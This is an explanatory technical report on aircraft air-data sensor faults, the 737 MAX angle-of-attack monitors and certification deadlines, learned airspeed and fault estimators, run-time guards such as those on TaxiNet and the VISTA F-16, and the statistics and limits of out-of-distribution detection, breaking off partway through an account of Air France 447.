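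The number of failures in the records also matters, and it may have been small. If the records covered five million two-hour flights, they would include about one failure at the rate of stick-shaker activations that Boeing gave the Lion Air investigators, or about 20 at KNKT's higher estimate of one failure per million sensor hours. Even if the monitors caught all 20, they could still miss up to 14% of failures, at 95% confidence.

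Boeing's article gives no false-alarm rate, and a detection rate means little without one. A monitor that rejected every vane on every flight would also catch every failure. Because real failures are so rare, even a very low false-alarm rate could lead pilots to doubt the alert. One false alarm per million flights would produce five in the same five million flights, possibly more than the number of real failures.

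Boeing could also use the flight records to estimate the false-alarm rate, by running the monitors on all the flights with healthy vanes and counting the alarms. If there were none in five million flights, the rate would be below about 0.6 per million flights with 95% confidence.

### Deadlines for the rest of the fleet

The new system arrived much later than Boeing had planned. Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests* reported that flight tests were planned for 2022, but the FAA did not certify the 737-10 until 20 October 2026. The whole certification programme included nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

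That approval started two legal deadlines for the other MAX models. Congress had set them in December 2022, when it allowed the FAA to certify the 737-7 and 737-10 without a more modern crew-alerting system, as Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* explains. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out what the law requires:

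- **One year after certification, in October 2027,** the FAA must stop issuing first airworthiness certificates to MAX aircraft whose design lacks the enhanced system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalent changes.
- **Three years after certification, in October 2029,** nobody may operate a MAX without them.

Boeing has to pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. The company had already begun building aircraft with the necessary wiring, which should make the later work easier.

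Until 2029, some pilots may fly aircraft both with and without the new system. In its draft training report, the FAA requires them to learn how the checklists differ but considers self-study sufficient. It based that judgment on tests in a fixed-base simulator and did not evaluate pilots moving from an aircraft with the new system to one without it. Those pilots would have to return to the longer checklist, with no AOA FAIL alert to identify the faulty vane.

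## Learned components tested on aircraft and flight data

The new 737 MAX monitors check each vane against rules that engineers wrote. A learned model can instead learn the relations between sensors from recorded flights. Researchers have trained such models to estimate airspeed and angle of attack, so that a computer can check a sensor's readings or replace them if the sensor is faulty. They have also let learned models steer aircraft, usually under a run-time monitor, a separate component that can switch the model off.

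### Airspeed without a pitot probe

Ultralight aircraft often have no room for spare air-data sensors. *Robust Synthetic Air Data Estimation via Kalman-Aided Deep Learning Approach* (Bang, Lerro and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to estimate airspeed, angle of attack and sideslip on an Italian ultralight, the Nando Groppo G70. The network has 11 inputs: the roll and pitch angles, three load factors, three rotation rates and the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. None of these inputs comes from a pitot probe or vane, so ice on those sensors cannot corrupt the estimate.

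In steady flight, the elevator position largely determines the angle of attack. If the weight and load factor are also known, the lift equation then gives the speed.

The researchers recorded four flights on the same aircraft, which carried a pitot boom for reference. They trained the network on one flight of 69 minutes and tested it on the other three, which lasted just over three hours in total. These are the root-mean-square errors:

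| Test flight | Airspeed | Angle of attack | Sideslip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m/s | 0.9° | 1.5° |
| 2 | 1.1 m/s | 0.8° | 1.2° |
| 3 | 1.7 m/s | 1.2° | 2.0° |

The researchers had also used flight 1 to choose the network's settings, so flights 2 and 3 are fairer tests.

The inputs do not include weight. If the aircraft were 10% heavier than on the training flight, the same angle of attack and load factor would correspond to a speed about 5% higher, or 1.5 m/s at 30 m/s. This difference is as large as the reported error. A second person on board could add more than 10% to an ultralight's weight.

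A Kalman filter then checks the network's output. It predicts the next airspeed and angles from the measured accelerations and attitude, and rejects the network's output if it is too far from the prediction. For a single quantity, the test is whether ν²/P exceeds a threshold, where ν is the difference and P is its expected variance. If the standard deviation is 1 m/s, a difference of 4 m/s gives 16, while about 95% of normal outputs give a value below 4.

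To test the filter, the researchers added noise to some of the network's outputs and delayed others by about three seconds. The filter reduced the airspeed error from 1.20 to 1.14 m/s and the angle-of-attack error from 0.90° to 0.82°. These gains are modest, and the test does not show what would happen if a sensor feeding the network failed, such as an accelerometer or elevator sensor. The filter would also let a constant error through, because its own estimate would gradually move to match the network's.

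Bang and colleagues have not yet tested the system above 30 m/s or at the high angles of attack near a stall, where a pilot would most need to know the correct speed.

### Detecting an iced vane

Airbus and LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, are developing a learned fault detector for airliners. *Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis* (Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) describes two models for each of three measurements: angle of attack, total pressure and static pressure. One model estimates the value from other data at the same moment, including GPS, inertial data and control-surface positions. The other predicts it from the data leading up to that moment. If a measurement differs too much from the estimates, the detector replaces it with an estimate.

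The training data came from about 100 hours of test flights by a single-aisle airliner. The researchers then simulated a vane that loses sensitivity as ice builds up, but their presentation gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

Loss of sensitivity is hard to detect for a reason that applies to any monitor. Suppose ice forms while the angle of attack is α₀, and afterwards the vane follows only a fraction k of each change. It then reads

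α₀ + k(α − α₀)

and its error is (1 − k)(α − α₀). A healthy vane has k = 1, and the frozen vanes on XL Airways 888T had k = 0. With k = 0.3, a 1° change in angle leaves an error of 0.7°, which could easily be within the estimator's own error. A 6° change leaves 4.2°. As long as the angle stays at α₀ the reading is correct, so no comparison can expose the fault until the aircraft slows, climbs or turns.

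The Airbus design also assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time. Ice that affects the pitot probes and vanes together would break this assumption.

In *Hybrid Kalman filter and physics-informed long short-term memory network* (2026), researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology inserted faults into recordings from ATTAS, a research aircraft. They report detecting ramp faults, in which the false angle grows steadily, within 0.18 seconds. How useful that is depends on the slope. At 10° per second the reading is 1.8° wrong after 0.18 seconds, but at 0.1° per second it is only 0.018° wrong, and a detector would need much longer to distinguish the fault from noise.

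In this system, a Kalman filter built on a physical model detects the fault by tracking each sensor's offset and sensitivity. The learned part, a network, supplies an angle only when two vanes have failed. It performed best when 15% of its training score depended on satisfying the physical equations and the rest on matching the data.

### Where the flight data come from

Published accuracy figures for such systems can be misleading. Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors*, examined more than 40 papers and found that most of the data-driven ones used simulated data. Simulators can produce unlimited data, but the data often differ in important ways from those of real flights. Airline recordings are the most realistic, but they do not include flight at the limits of what the aircraft can do. Test flights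 do reach those limits, but they cover only a few individual aircraft, and manufacturers keep the data secret.

The review also questions the results of a paper that took its training and validation data from the same flights. Successive samples from one flight are almost identical, so this method tests a model mostly on near copies of its training data.

A study from Sandia National Laboratories has a milder form of this problem. In *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) placed vibration sensors inside the skin of a test body and trained a network to estimate speed and angle of attack from the vibrations. Ice and birds can't reach the sensors, which rely on different physics from a pitot probe or vane. The mean errors were 0.21% for speed and 0.44° for angle of attack. But the test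 data came from the middle of the same 16 wind-tunnel runs as the training data, at speeds of around 1,080 m/s, several times faster than an airliner. The experiment shows that the vibrations contain information about speed and angle of attack, but it doesn't show that the network would work on a new run.

Kilic and Unal used real airline recordings to train models that detect angle-of-attack and pitot faults, and reported no false alarms. This is better evidence about routine flights but weak evidence about stalls, which airline recordings almost never contain.

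### False alarms in unusual flight

A detector trained on routine flights could be especially harmful in a real stall. If its estimate stayed near the usual angles of attack while the vane correctly read 20°, it could reject the vane's reading and deprive the stall protection of correct data.

EASA launched a research project with Airbus and TU Delft to detect several air-data probes failing together in a consistent way, using physical models, learned models or both. Goupil (2026), in *Enhanced Fault Detection and Diagnosis Solutions for Air Data Systems*, sets out fault-free situations in which the project's monitors must stay silent. They include:

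- flight-test recordings of stalls and of long sideslips in cruise
- ten seconds with the stick fully back or fully forward, at various weights, speeds and flap settings
- a headwind or tailwind that reaches 90 knots in 190 seconds
- four wind patterns reconstructed from real flights, one of which had activated the angle-of-attack protection
- a very long, steady cruise, in case the monitor's estimates slowly drift

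This test is much harder than one on routine airline data. Goupil acknowledges that no set of scenarios could cover every combination of aircraft configuration, flight condition and manoeuvre, because there are too many.

A monitor that raises no false alarms on a small data set could also still raise many in service. If it raised none in 100 hours, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate would be about three per 100 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 6,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day would have about 1,800 false alarms daily.

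### Putting a guard around a learned controller

A learned model that controls the aircraft needs a different safeguard, because its errors immediately affect the aircraft's path. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a high-performance controller, here the learned model, normally operates the system without a guarantee of safety. A run-time monitor decides when to switch to a simple controller that can handle dangerous situations.

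With this design, engineers can concentrate on the monitor, the simple controller and the switch instead of proving the learned model safe. It works only if the monitor and the simple controller have data that the learned model's fault cannot also corrupt, and if the switch happens while the simple controller can still recover.

### TaxiNet

Boeing's TaxiNet was an early trial of this idea. The system keeps an aircraft on the centreline as it taxis along a runway. According to *SAVER* (2024), which uses it as a test case, a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B supplies the images. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, in metres and its heading angle, θ, in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

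φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The rule applies 8.1° of corrective steering to an aircraft that is 5 m off the line and pointing 10° away from it. If the network wrongly reported the same 5 m offset for an aircraft that was correctly lined up, the rule would steer it 3.7° off course.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how Boeing researchers and academics searched for such errors in the X-Plane flight simulator. They generated runway scenarios automatically, found cases where the system failed and retrained the network. Retraining removed several kinds of failure, but engineers cannot train a network on every combination of light, weather and paint.

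Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, therefore added monitors to Boeing's taxiing platform, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four of them:

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Works out distance from the centreline by adding up GPS velocity | By default |
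| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to correct the GPS position |
| Inertial | Works out distance by adding up accelerations | When both of the others are unavailable |
| Confidence | Tests whether the image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow fastest. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute, while a velocity error of 0.05 m/s produces only 3 m after a minute.

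The monitors could command normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft was and where it would come to rest. For example, an aircraft that is taxiing at 5 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and is pointing 10° off the runway's direction needs 12.5 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways on the way. If the monitor's position estimate could be wrong by 3 m, the monitor has to command a halt at least 5.2 m from the runway edge. At half the speed, the sideways drift is 0.5 m. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

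The Collins team created unfamiliar light by training one network only on morning images and running it at 16:00. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at 12:00. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. A change in light could not affect the GPS and inertial monitors, because they do not use images. The computer-vision monitor is less independent of the network, because glare could degrade the images for both.

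The demonstration shows that the arrangement can work against a defect the team deliberately created, but it does not measure how often the monitors would miss a defect.

### Markings, lights and noise

Later work on TaxiNet supports monitoring the aircraft's position rather than the quality of the network's estimate. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that the network could mistake other runway markings for the centreline and steer the aircraft into a failure. The network also performed poorly near the runway's edges. On some runways, a scene that caused a failure by day did not cause one at night, because the centreline lights helped the network.

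The size of the network's error was a poor predictor of whether the aircraft would fail. One likely reason is that a 2 m error may not matter in the middle of the runway but can be serious near the edge. Disagreement within an ensemble of networks was also a poor predictor, as one would expect if the networks made similar mistakes.

The *SAVER* experiment added random noise to every pixel of the images and started the aircraft 5 m from the centreline, pointing 10° off. After 100 m of taxiing, the aircraft's likelihood of being within 1 m of the line was below 90%. The network itself was not at fault, so retraining it on clean images would not help.

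He and Schumann (2024) continued the work in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, combining a run-time monitor with statistical tests aimed at EASA's guidelines for machine learning. Cofer's team moved on to avoiding other aircraft in flight, and *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the team's 2022 paper on a flight test of a guarded network.

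### Guarded controllers in flight

An aircraft in flight can't stop as a taxiing one can, so it needs a fallback that keeps it flying. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes a small-scale test of such a fallback by US Air Force researchers. Neural networks that had learned by trial and error to inspect a spacecraft flew uncrewed aircraft under a run-time guard.

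*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented recent trial on a full-size aircraft. It tested a guard called Guardrails, designed to supervise human or AI pilots, on VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. A human, not a learned controller, flew all five flights and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-load and location. Guardrails enforced the limits in all 14 test scenarios.

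Guardrails needs a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, and a function h that is positive while the aircraft is within its limits. From the current state x, it simulates the backup manoeuvre for T seconds and calculates

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(final state), lowest value of h along the way }

where h_b is positive or zero if the manoeuvre ends in a condition that it can maintain indefinitely. As long as h_I is not negative, the aircraft can still recover. The guard has to act before h_I falls below zero.

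Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre's, gradually giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit, whereas a simple guard would switch completely to the backup. In the simplest form of blending, if the pilot commands 6 g, the backup commands 1 g and the backup has a weight of 0.4, the result is 4 g. The pilot keeps partial control, and the aircraft handles as usual when it is far from any limit.

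The calculation is only as accurate as the measurements in x. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s and its backup manoeuvre can produce a net upward acceleration of 2 g. It will lose about 255 m before levelling off, so the guard must act at least that far above the altitude floor. If the altimeter reads 300 m too high, the guard will act when the aircraft is about 45 m below the floor.

An error in the opposite direction could make the guard override a pilot or learned controller that was flying correctly, much as the A330's protections did on Qantas 72. A guard that can override the controls needs its own checks on its inputs, such as an independent estimate of altitude or angle of attack.

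### How far a few flights go

The system succeeded in all 14 scenarios, which is encouraging, especially because the pilot was trying to make it fail. The failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The mathematical guarantee behind Guardrails covers many more situations, but it holds only if the aircraft model and the measurements are accurate enough.

A guard can in principle make up for an unreliable learned controller. If the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one error in a million, the combination fails once in a billion hours. To show such a low miss rate by testing alone, engineers would have to test the guard on about three million dangerous errors without a miss. Multiplying the two rates also assumes, as with redundant sensors, that the controller and guard fail independently, which they would not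 if the same corrupted sensor fed both.

Small data sets also contain very few real sensor faults. At KNKT's estimate of one vane failure per million sensor hours, an airliner with three vanes would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of a failure during 100 hours of test flights. Researchers therefore have to simulate faults, and the detection rates they report apply only to the kinds they simulated. The false label on Qantas 72 and the miscalibrated vane on Lion Air 610 would be useful to add to these simulations, because the investigators published enough detail to reproduce both.

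## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A run-time guard can take over from a learned model only if something triggers the switch. One possible trigger is an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most experiments on these detectors use photographs, but some recent ones use time series and simulated sensor faults.

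### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors need only familiar data to set up:

1. Train the model on familiar data.
2. Choose a formula that gives each input an unfamiliarity score.
3. Score some familiar inputs that the model has not seen, and set a threshold that only a few of them exceed, for example 5%.
4. In operation, score every new input and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

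The simplest formula uses the model's confidence in its output. A classifier computes a number f_k for each class k and turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_c e^(f_c)

An input counts as unfamiliar if the classifier's largest probability is low. If a classifier for cats, dogs and birds computes scores of 6, 2 and 1, the largest probability is 98%. If it computes 2, 1.5 and 1, the largest is only 51%. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method in 2016 as a simple baseline. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it remains competitive with newer methods.

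Other detectors measure distance in feature space. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an input just before its final output. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where z is the input's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The same formula works on raw sensor readings. For two readings that are a and b standard deviations from their averages and have correlation ρ, it becomes

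D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose angle of attack and airspeed have a correlation of −0.9 in routine flight. An angle 1.5 standard deviations above average with a speed 1.5 below gives a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 2.4, which is ordinary. If both are 1.5 above average, D² is 45. A threshold of 6, which would give about 5% false alarms on normally distributed data, would catch this second combination even though neither reading is unusual on its own.

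A detector can also fit a probability density p(x) to the training data and use −log p(x) as the score, which is higher for less likely inputs. A related score is the squared difference between an input and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. This score can miss unfamiliar inputs because some autoencoders rebuild them well too.

Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that generative models, which learn the probability distribution of their training data, can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. To see how this can happen, suppose a sensor's random noise follows a standard normal distribution. The sequence of 100 noise values with the highest probability density is all zeros. Its density is about e⁵⁰ times that of a typical sequence, yet a working sensor would practically never produce it.

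Finally, a detector can compare the outputs of M models in an ensemble. The score is their variance,

(1/M) · Σ_m ‖y_m − ȳ‖²

where y_m is the output of model m and ȳ is the average. Five airspeed estimates of 270, 271, 272, 273 and 274 knots give a score of 2, while 252, 262, 272, 282 and 292 give 200. Li and colleagues object that more training data makes the models agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs. In a related experiment that represented uncertainty about a network's last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew.

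### How to measure a detector

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, or AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

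Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Many papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, use a similar name, FPR@95, for the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a high false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs also flags 36% of familiar ones. Reducing false alarms to 5% at the same detection rate requires an AUROC of 0.99.

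Li and colleagues use such a pair of distributions to show that an accurate model of familiar data can be a worse detector than an inaccurate one. Scoring inputs by how unlikely they are under the true familiar distribution lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86. This happens because the score also treats very low values as unfamiliar, while the unfamiliar inputs in this example are mostly high.

### Results on images

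The results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows how many unfamiliar images the best detector for each dataset missed, with a 5% false-alarm rate and the most accurate classifier:

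| Unfamiliar images | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked to exclude familiar classes | 16.9% |
| Close-ups of textures | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier set | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set. Each was originally labeled as a familiar class, but trained annotators agreed that it showed something else, often a closely related species or object. These images were collected the same way as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in style.

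The table overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because engineers would have to choose one before knowing what kind of unfamiliar input was coming. For the classifier ResNet-50, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance beats the confidence baseline on textures, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.82, but does far worse on nature photographs, with 0.64 against 0.88.

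Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to detect when they resemble the familiar data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector that compares images with text labels. When the familiar data was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the detector's AUROC was 0.9997 on handwritten digits but 0.84 on a similar set of photographs.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to text, and gave them names of things outside the 1,000 classes. The best detector missed 51% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images when a language model suggested the names, but only 6% when it was given the true names of the unfamiliar objects. The model's features therefore contained most of the necessary information, but the detector could use it only with the true names, which would not be available in operation.

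A similar problem can inflate published results. Some researchers fit a combination of several scores on a sample of unfamiliar images, then test it on other images from the same dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) instead held out the entire dataset of unfamiliar images. The reported gains grew over the series of combinations tested, but performance on the held-out dataset did not improve.

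### Results on time series and sensor faults

Detection methods developed for images often work poorly on time series. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 13 collections of multichannel time series, including recordings of movement and road traffic. They trained classifiers on half the classes in each collection and used the other half as unfamiliar data. Detecting unfamiliar classes from the same collection is harder than telling brain recordings from industrial data, which differ in obvious ways.

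Most of the detectors performed poorly. The best ones modeled the features of each familiar class separately, for example by reducing the features to a few main directions and measuring how much information was lost.

The closest recent experiment to a sensor failure on an aircraft uses a simulated lunar lander. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, set up eight detectors using 30 normal runs controlled by a neural network. They then introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through new runs, with 20 runs for each kind. These are some of the results:

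| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Statistics over a time window | 0.999 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Statistics over a time window | 0.998 |
| Engine command stuck | Density estimate | 0.919 |
| Gradual change in how the lander moves | Prediction error | 0.869 |
| Readings delayed by up to 10 time steps | Prediction error | 0.697 |
| Change only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 |

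Delayed readings are hard to detect because each is a real reading from a normal run with only its timing wrong. The prediction-error detector had the best average, 0.874, because it checks whether each state follows from the previous state and the engine command. Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649. These results come from one simple simulation, so the ranking may not hold for aircraft, but they suggest that a detector for sensor faults should consider time and control inputs.

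In some fields the detectors barely work. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector without access to examples of failure had a median AUROC within 0.01 of random guessing.

### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether these failures reflect poor methods or a limit on any method that learns only from familiar data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error rate approaches the lowest possible as the training data grow, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. With one familiar class, the error rate is

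R = (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate) + π · (miss rate)

where π is the unknown share of inputs that are unfamiliar.

Detection cannot be learned if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones fall in the same region, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, the error rate is 9.9% with an alarm for every input in the region and 0.5% with no alarm there. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the rates are 5% and 25%. The best rule changes, but the training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can learn which rule to use. Fang and colleagues proved this for common neural-network detectors with one familiar class, and suspect there are exceptions with several classes.

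Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the examples don't determine which gaps contain familiar inputs. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues showed that detection across all non-overlapping cases is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensor readings meet this condition, but this helps little in practice because three 19-bit readings have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ combinations. Recording each combination once, at 25 a second, would take about 180 million years.

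The result is more encouraging if every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more training examples fill the familiar region.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by letting the amount of training data needed depend on the distribution. They found that a lack of overlap alone is still not enough, but that adding either a fixed gap or a sufficiently smooth probability density makes detection learnable. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so changing the measure does not remove the original limit.

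These theorems rule out a universal detector but still allow useful detectors for particular faults. However, small sensor errors often produce readings that also occur in normal flight, which is the overlapping case. Engineers making a safety argument can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on familiar data, but *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that they have no representative sample of unknown inputs from which to measure its detection rate.

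### Is unfamiliarity the right target?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should detect wrong outputs, whether or not the input is familiar. A model can be wrong on a familiar input and right on an unfamiliar one.

One experiment simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images for two types of network, using the known labels of 27 unfamiliar datasets. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse on images altered by blur, brightness changes or deliberate attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

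In one of their examples, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers doubled their brightness. If half of the network's inputs were brightened, a detector that rejected exactly those images would catch only 76% of the errors, and about four out of five of the outputs it rejected would be correct.

Li and colleagues make a different objection, that the usual detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. A classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats almost entirely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.537. Across 14 larger models, detectors based on output confidence missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

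The best reply to Guérin and colleagues is that engineers need to know where their test results apply. If a model is wrong on 1% of familiar test inputs, they can design the rest of the system to tolerate that error rate. They have no known error rate for unfamiliar inputs, so an alarm on one is useful even when the model's output happens to be right. On this view, other monitors should catch errors on familiar inputs.

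That is a good reason to keep an unfamiliarity detector, but not to judge a whole monitoring system by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues themselves say that most existing detectors can be reused unmodified to catch errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to vision-based landing, agrees that many can. The reply does not answer Li and colleagues, because a detector that cannot recognise unfamiliar inputs cannot show where the test results stop applying.

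*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes an additional check on the network's internal features. It would reject an output if the features the network normally relies on were missing, even if the image looked valid and the output had high confidence.

### False alarms per hour

A flight computer may check its inputs many times a second, so even a 5% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. The A330 compares its angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second, or 90,000 times an hour. A detector that ran that often with a 5% false-alarm rate would give 4,500 false alarms an hour.

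A confirmation time, like those in conventional avionics, can reduce this number. Suppose the system acts only after 25 alarms in a row, which takes one second. If successive errors were independent, the chance of false alarms on all of 25 particular checks would be 0.05²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the system would practically never act on a false alarm.

Successive errors are unlikely to be independent, because the inputs hardly change in a twenty-fifth of a second. Turbulence or unusual loading of the aircraft can also keep a score high for much longer. Mittag and colleagues found that one detector's scores changed over a run even without a fault.

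A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next check also gives one with probability q, while the overall rate stays at 5%. A run of false alarms then lasts 1/(1 − q) checks on average, and the number of runs per hour that reach n checks is

4,500 · (1 − q) · qⁿ⁻¹

| Average length of a run | q | False alarms per hour after 1 s | After 2 s | After 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
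| 0.04 s (independent errors) | 0.05 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.2 s | 0.8 | 4 | 0.02 | practically 0 |
| 1 s | 0.96 | 68 | 24 | 0.007 |
| 10 s | 0.996 | 16 | 15 | 7 |

Confirmation works well when runs of false alarms are much shorter than the confirmation time. If the runs last ten seconds on average, doubling the confirmation time from one second to two removes only about a tenth of them. If an aircraft is heavier than any in the training data and its score stays above the threshold for the whole flight, no confirmation time will help. Engineers therefore need to measure both the share of individual checks that give a false alarm and how long runs of false alarms last on complete flights.

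Confirmation can also fail when a detector misses a few checks during a real fault. If it catches the fault on 95% of checks, and its misses are independent, the chance of 25 alarms in a row is 28%, so a fault that lasts exactly one second would usually go unconfirmed. Requiring 20 alarms out of 25 would allow up to five misses, but neither rule can confirm a fault that the detector scores as familiar every time.

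## The accident inputs put to avionics checks and to out-of-distribution detectors

An airliner's sensor checks and an out-of-distribution detector can both reject an input, but for different reasons:

| | Avionics check | Out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A duplicate sensor, a fixed limit or a physical relation | The training data |
| Meaning of an alarm | The reading conflicts with another measurement or with physics | The input is rare or absent in the training data |
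| Faulty source | A vote of three picks out one sensor, but the wrong one if the other two share a fault | Usually unknown, because one score covers the whole input |
| Basis of the threshold | Sensor tolerances and physical limits | The false-alarm rate on familiar data |
| Response | Specific, such as rejecting one unit or changing the control law | General, such as handing over to a fallback |

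Out-of-distribution detectors rarely identify the source of an anomaly. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, gives the same score if two readings, such as angle of attack and airspeed, swap places. A high score therefore can't show whether the vane or the pitot probe is wrong, or whether the aircraft is really doing something unusual.

Engineers can also calculate how large an error an avionics threshold lets through. The ATSB notes that the A330 would keep using angle-of-attack data with a sudden error below the threshold, but the effect would be very minor. Setting a threshold from healthy data limits false alarms but doesn't show which errors the detector will miss. Mittag and colleagues set the alarm for their prediction-error detector at the highest score it gave to held-out normal data. This detector was the best at scoring faulty moments above normal ones, but its alarm came an average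 of 272 time steps after a fault began. Each run ended 334 steps after the fault began, and runs with no alarm were counted as a delay of 334 steps.

### False speeds and a true angle on Air France 447

Some of the readings on Air France 447 that were far outside routine flight were false, and others were true. According to the BEA, the A330 was cruising at 35,000 ft on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed on the left display fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60, and the airspeed on the standby instrument fell moments later. The flight controls reverted to alternate law.

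All three displayed speeds were correct again about a minute later. By then the aircraft had climbed and slowed, and from 02:10:51 the stall warning sounded continuously.

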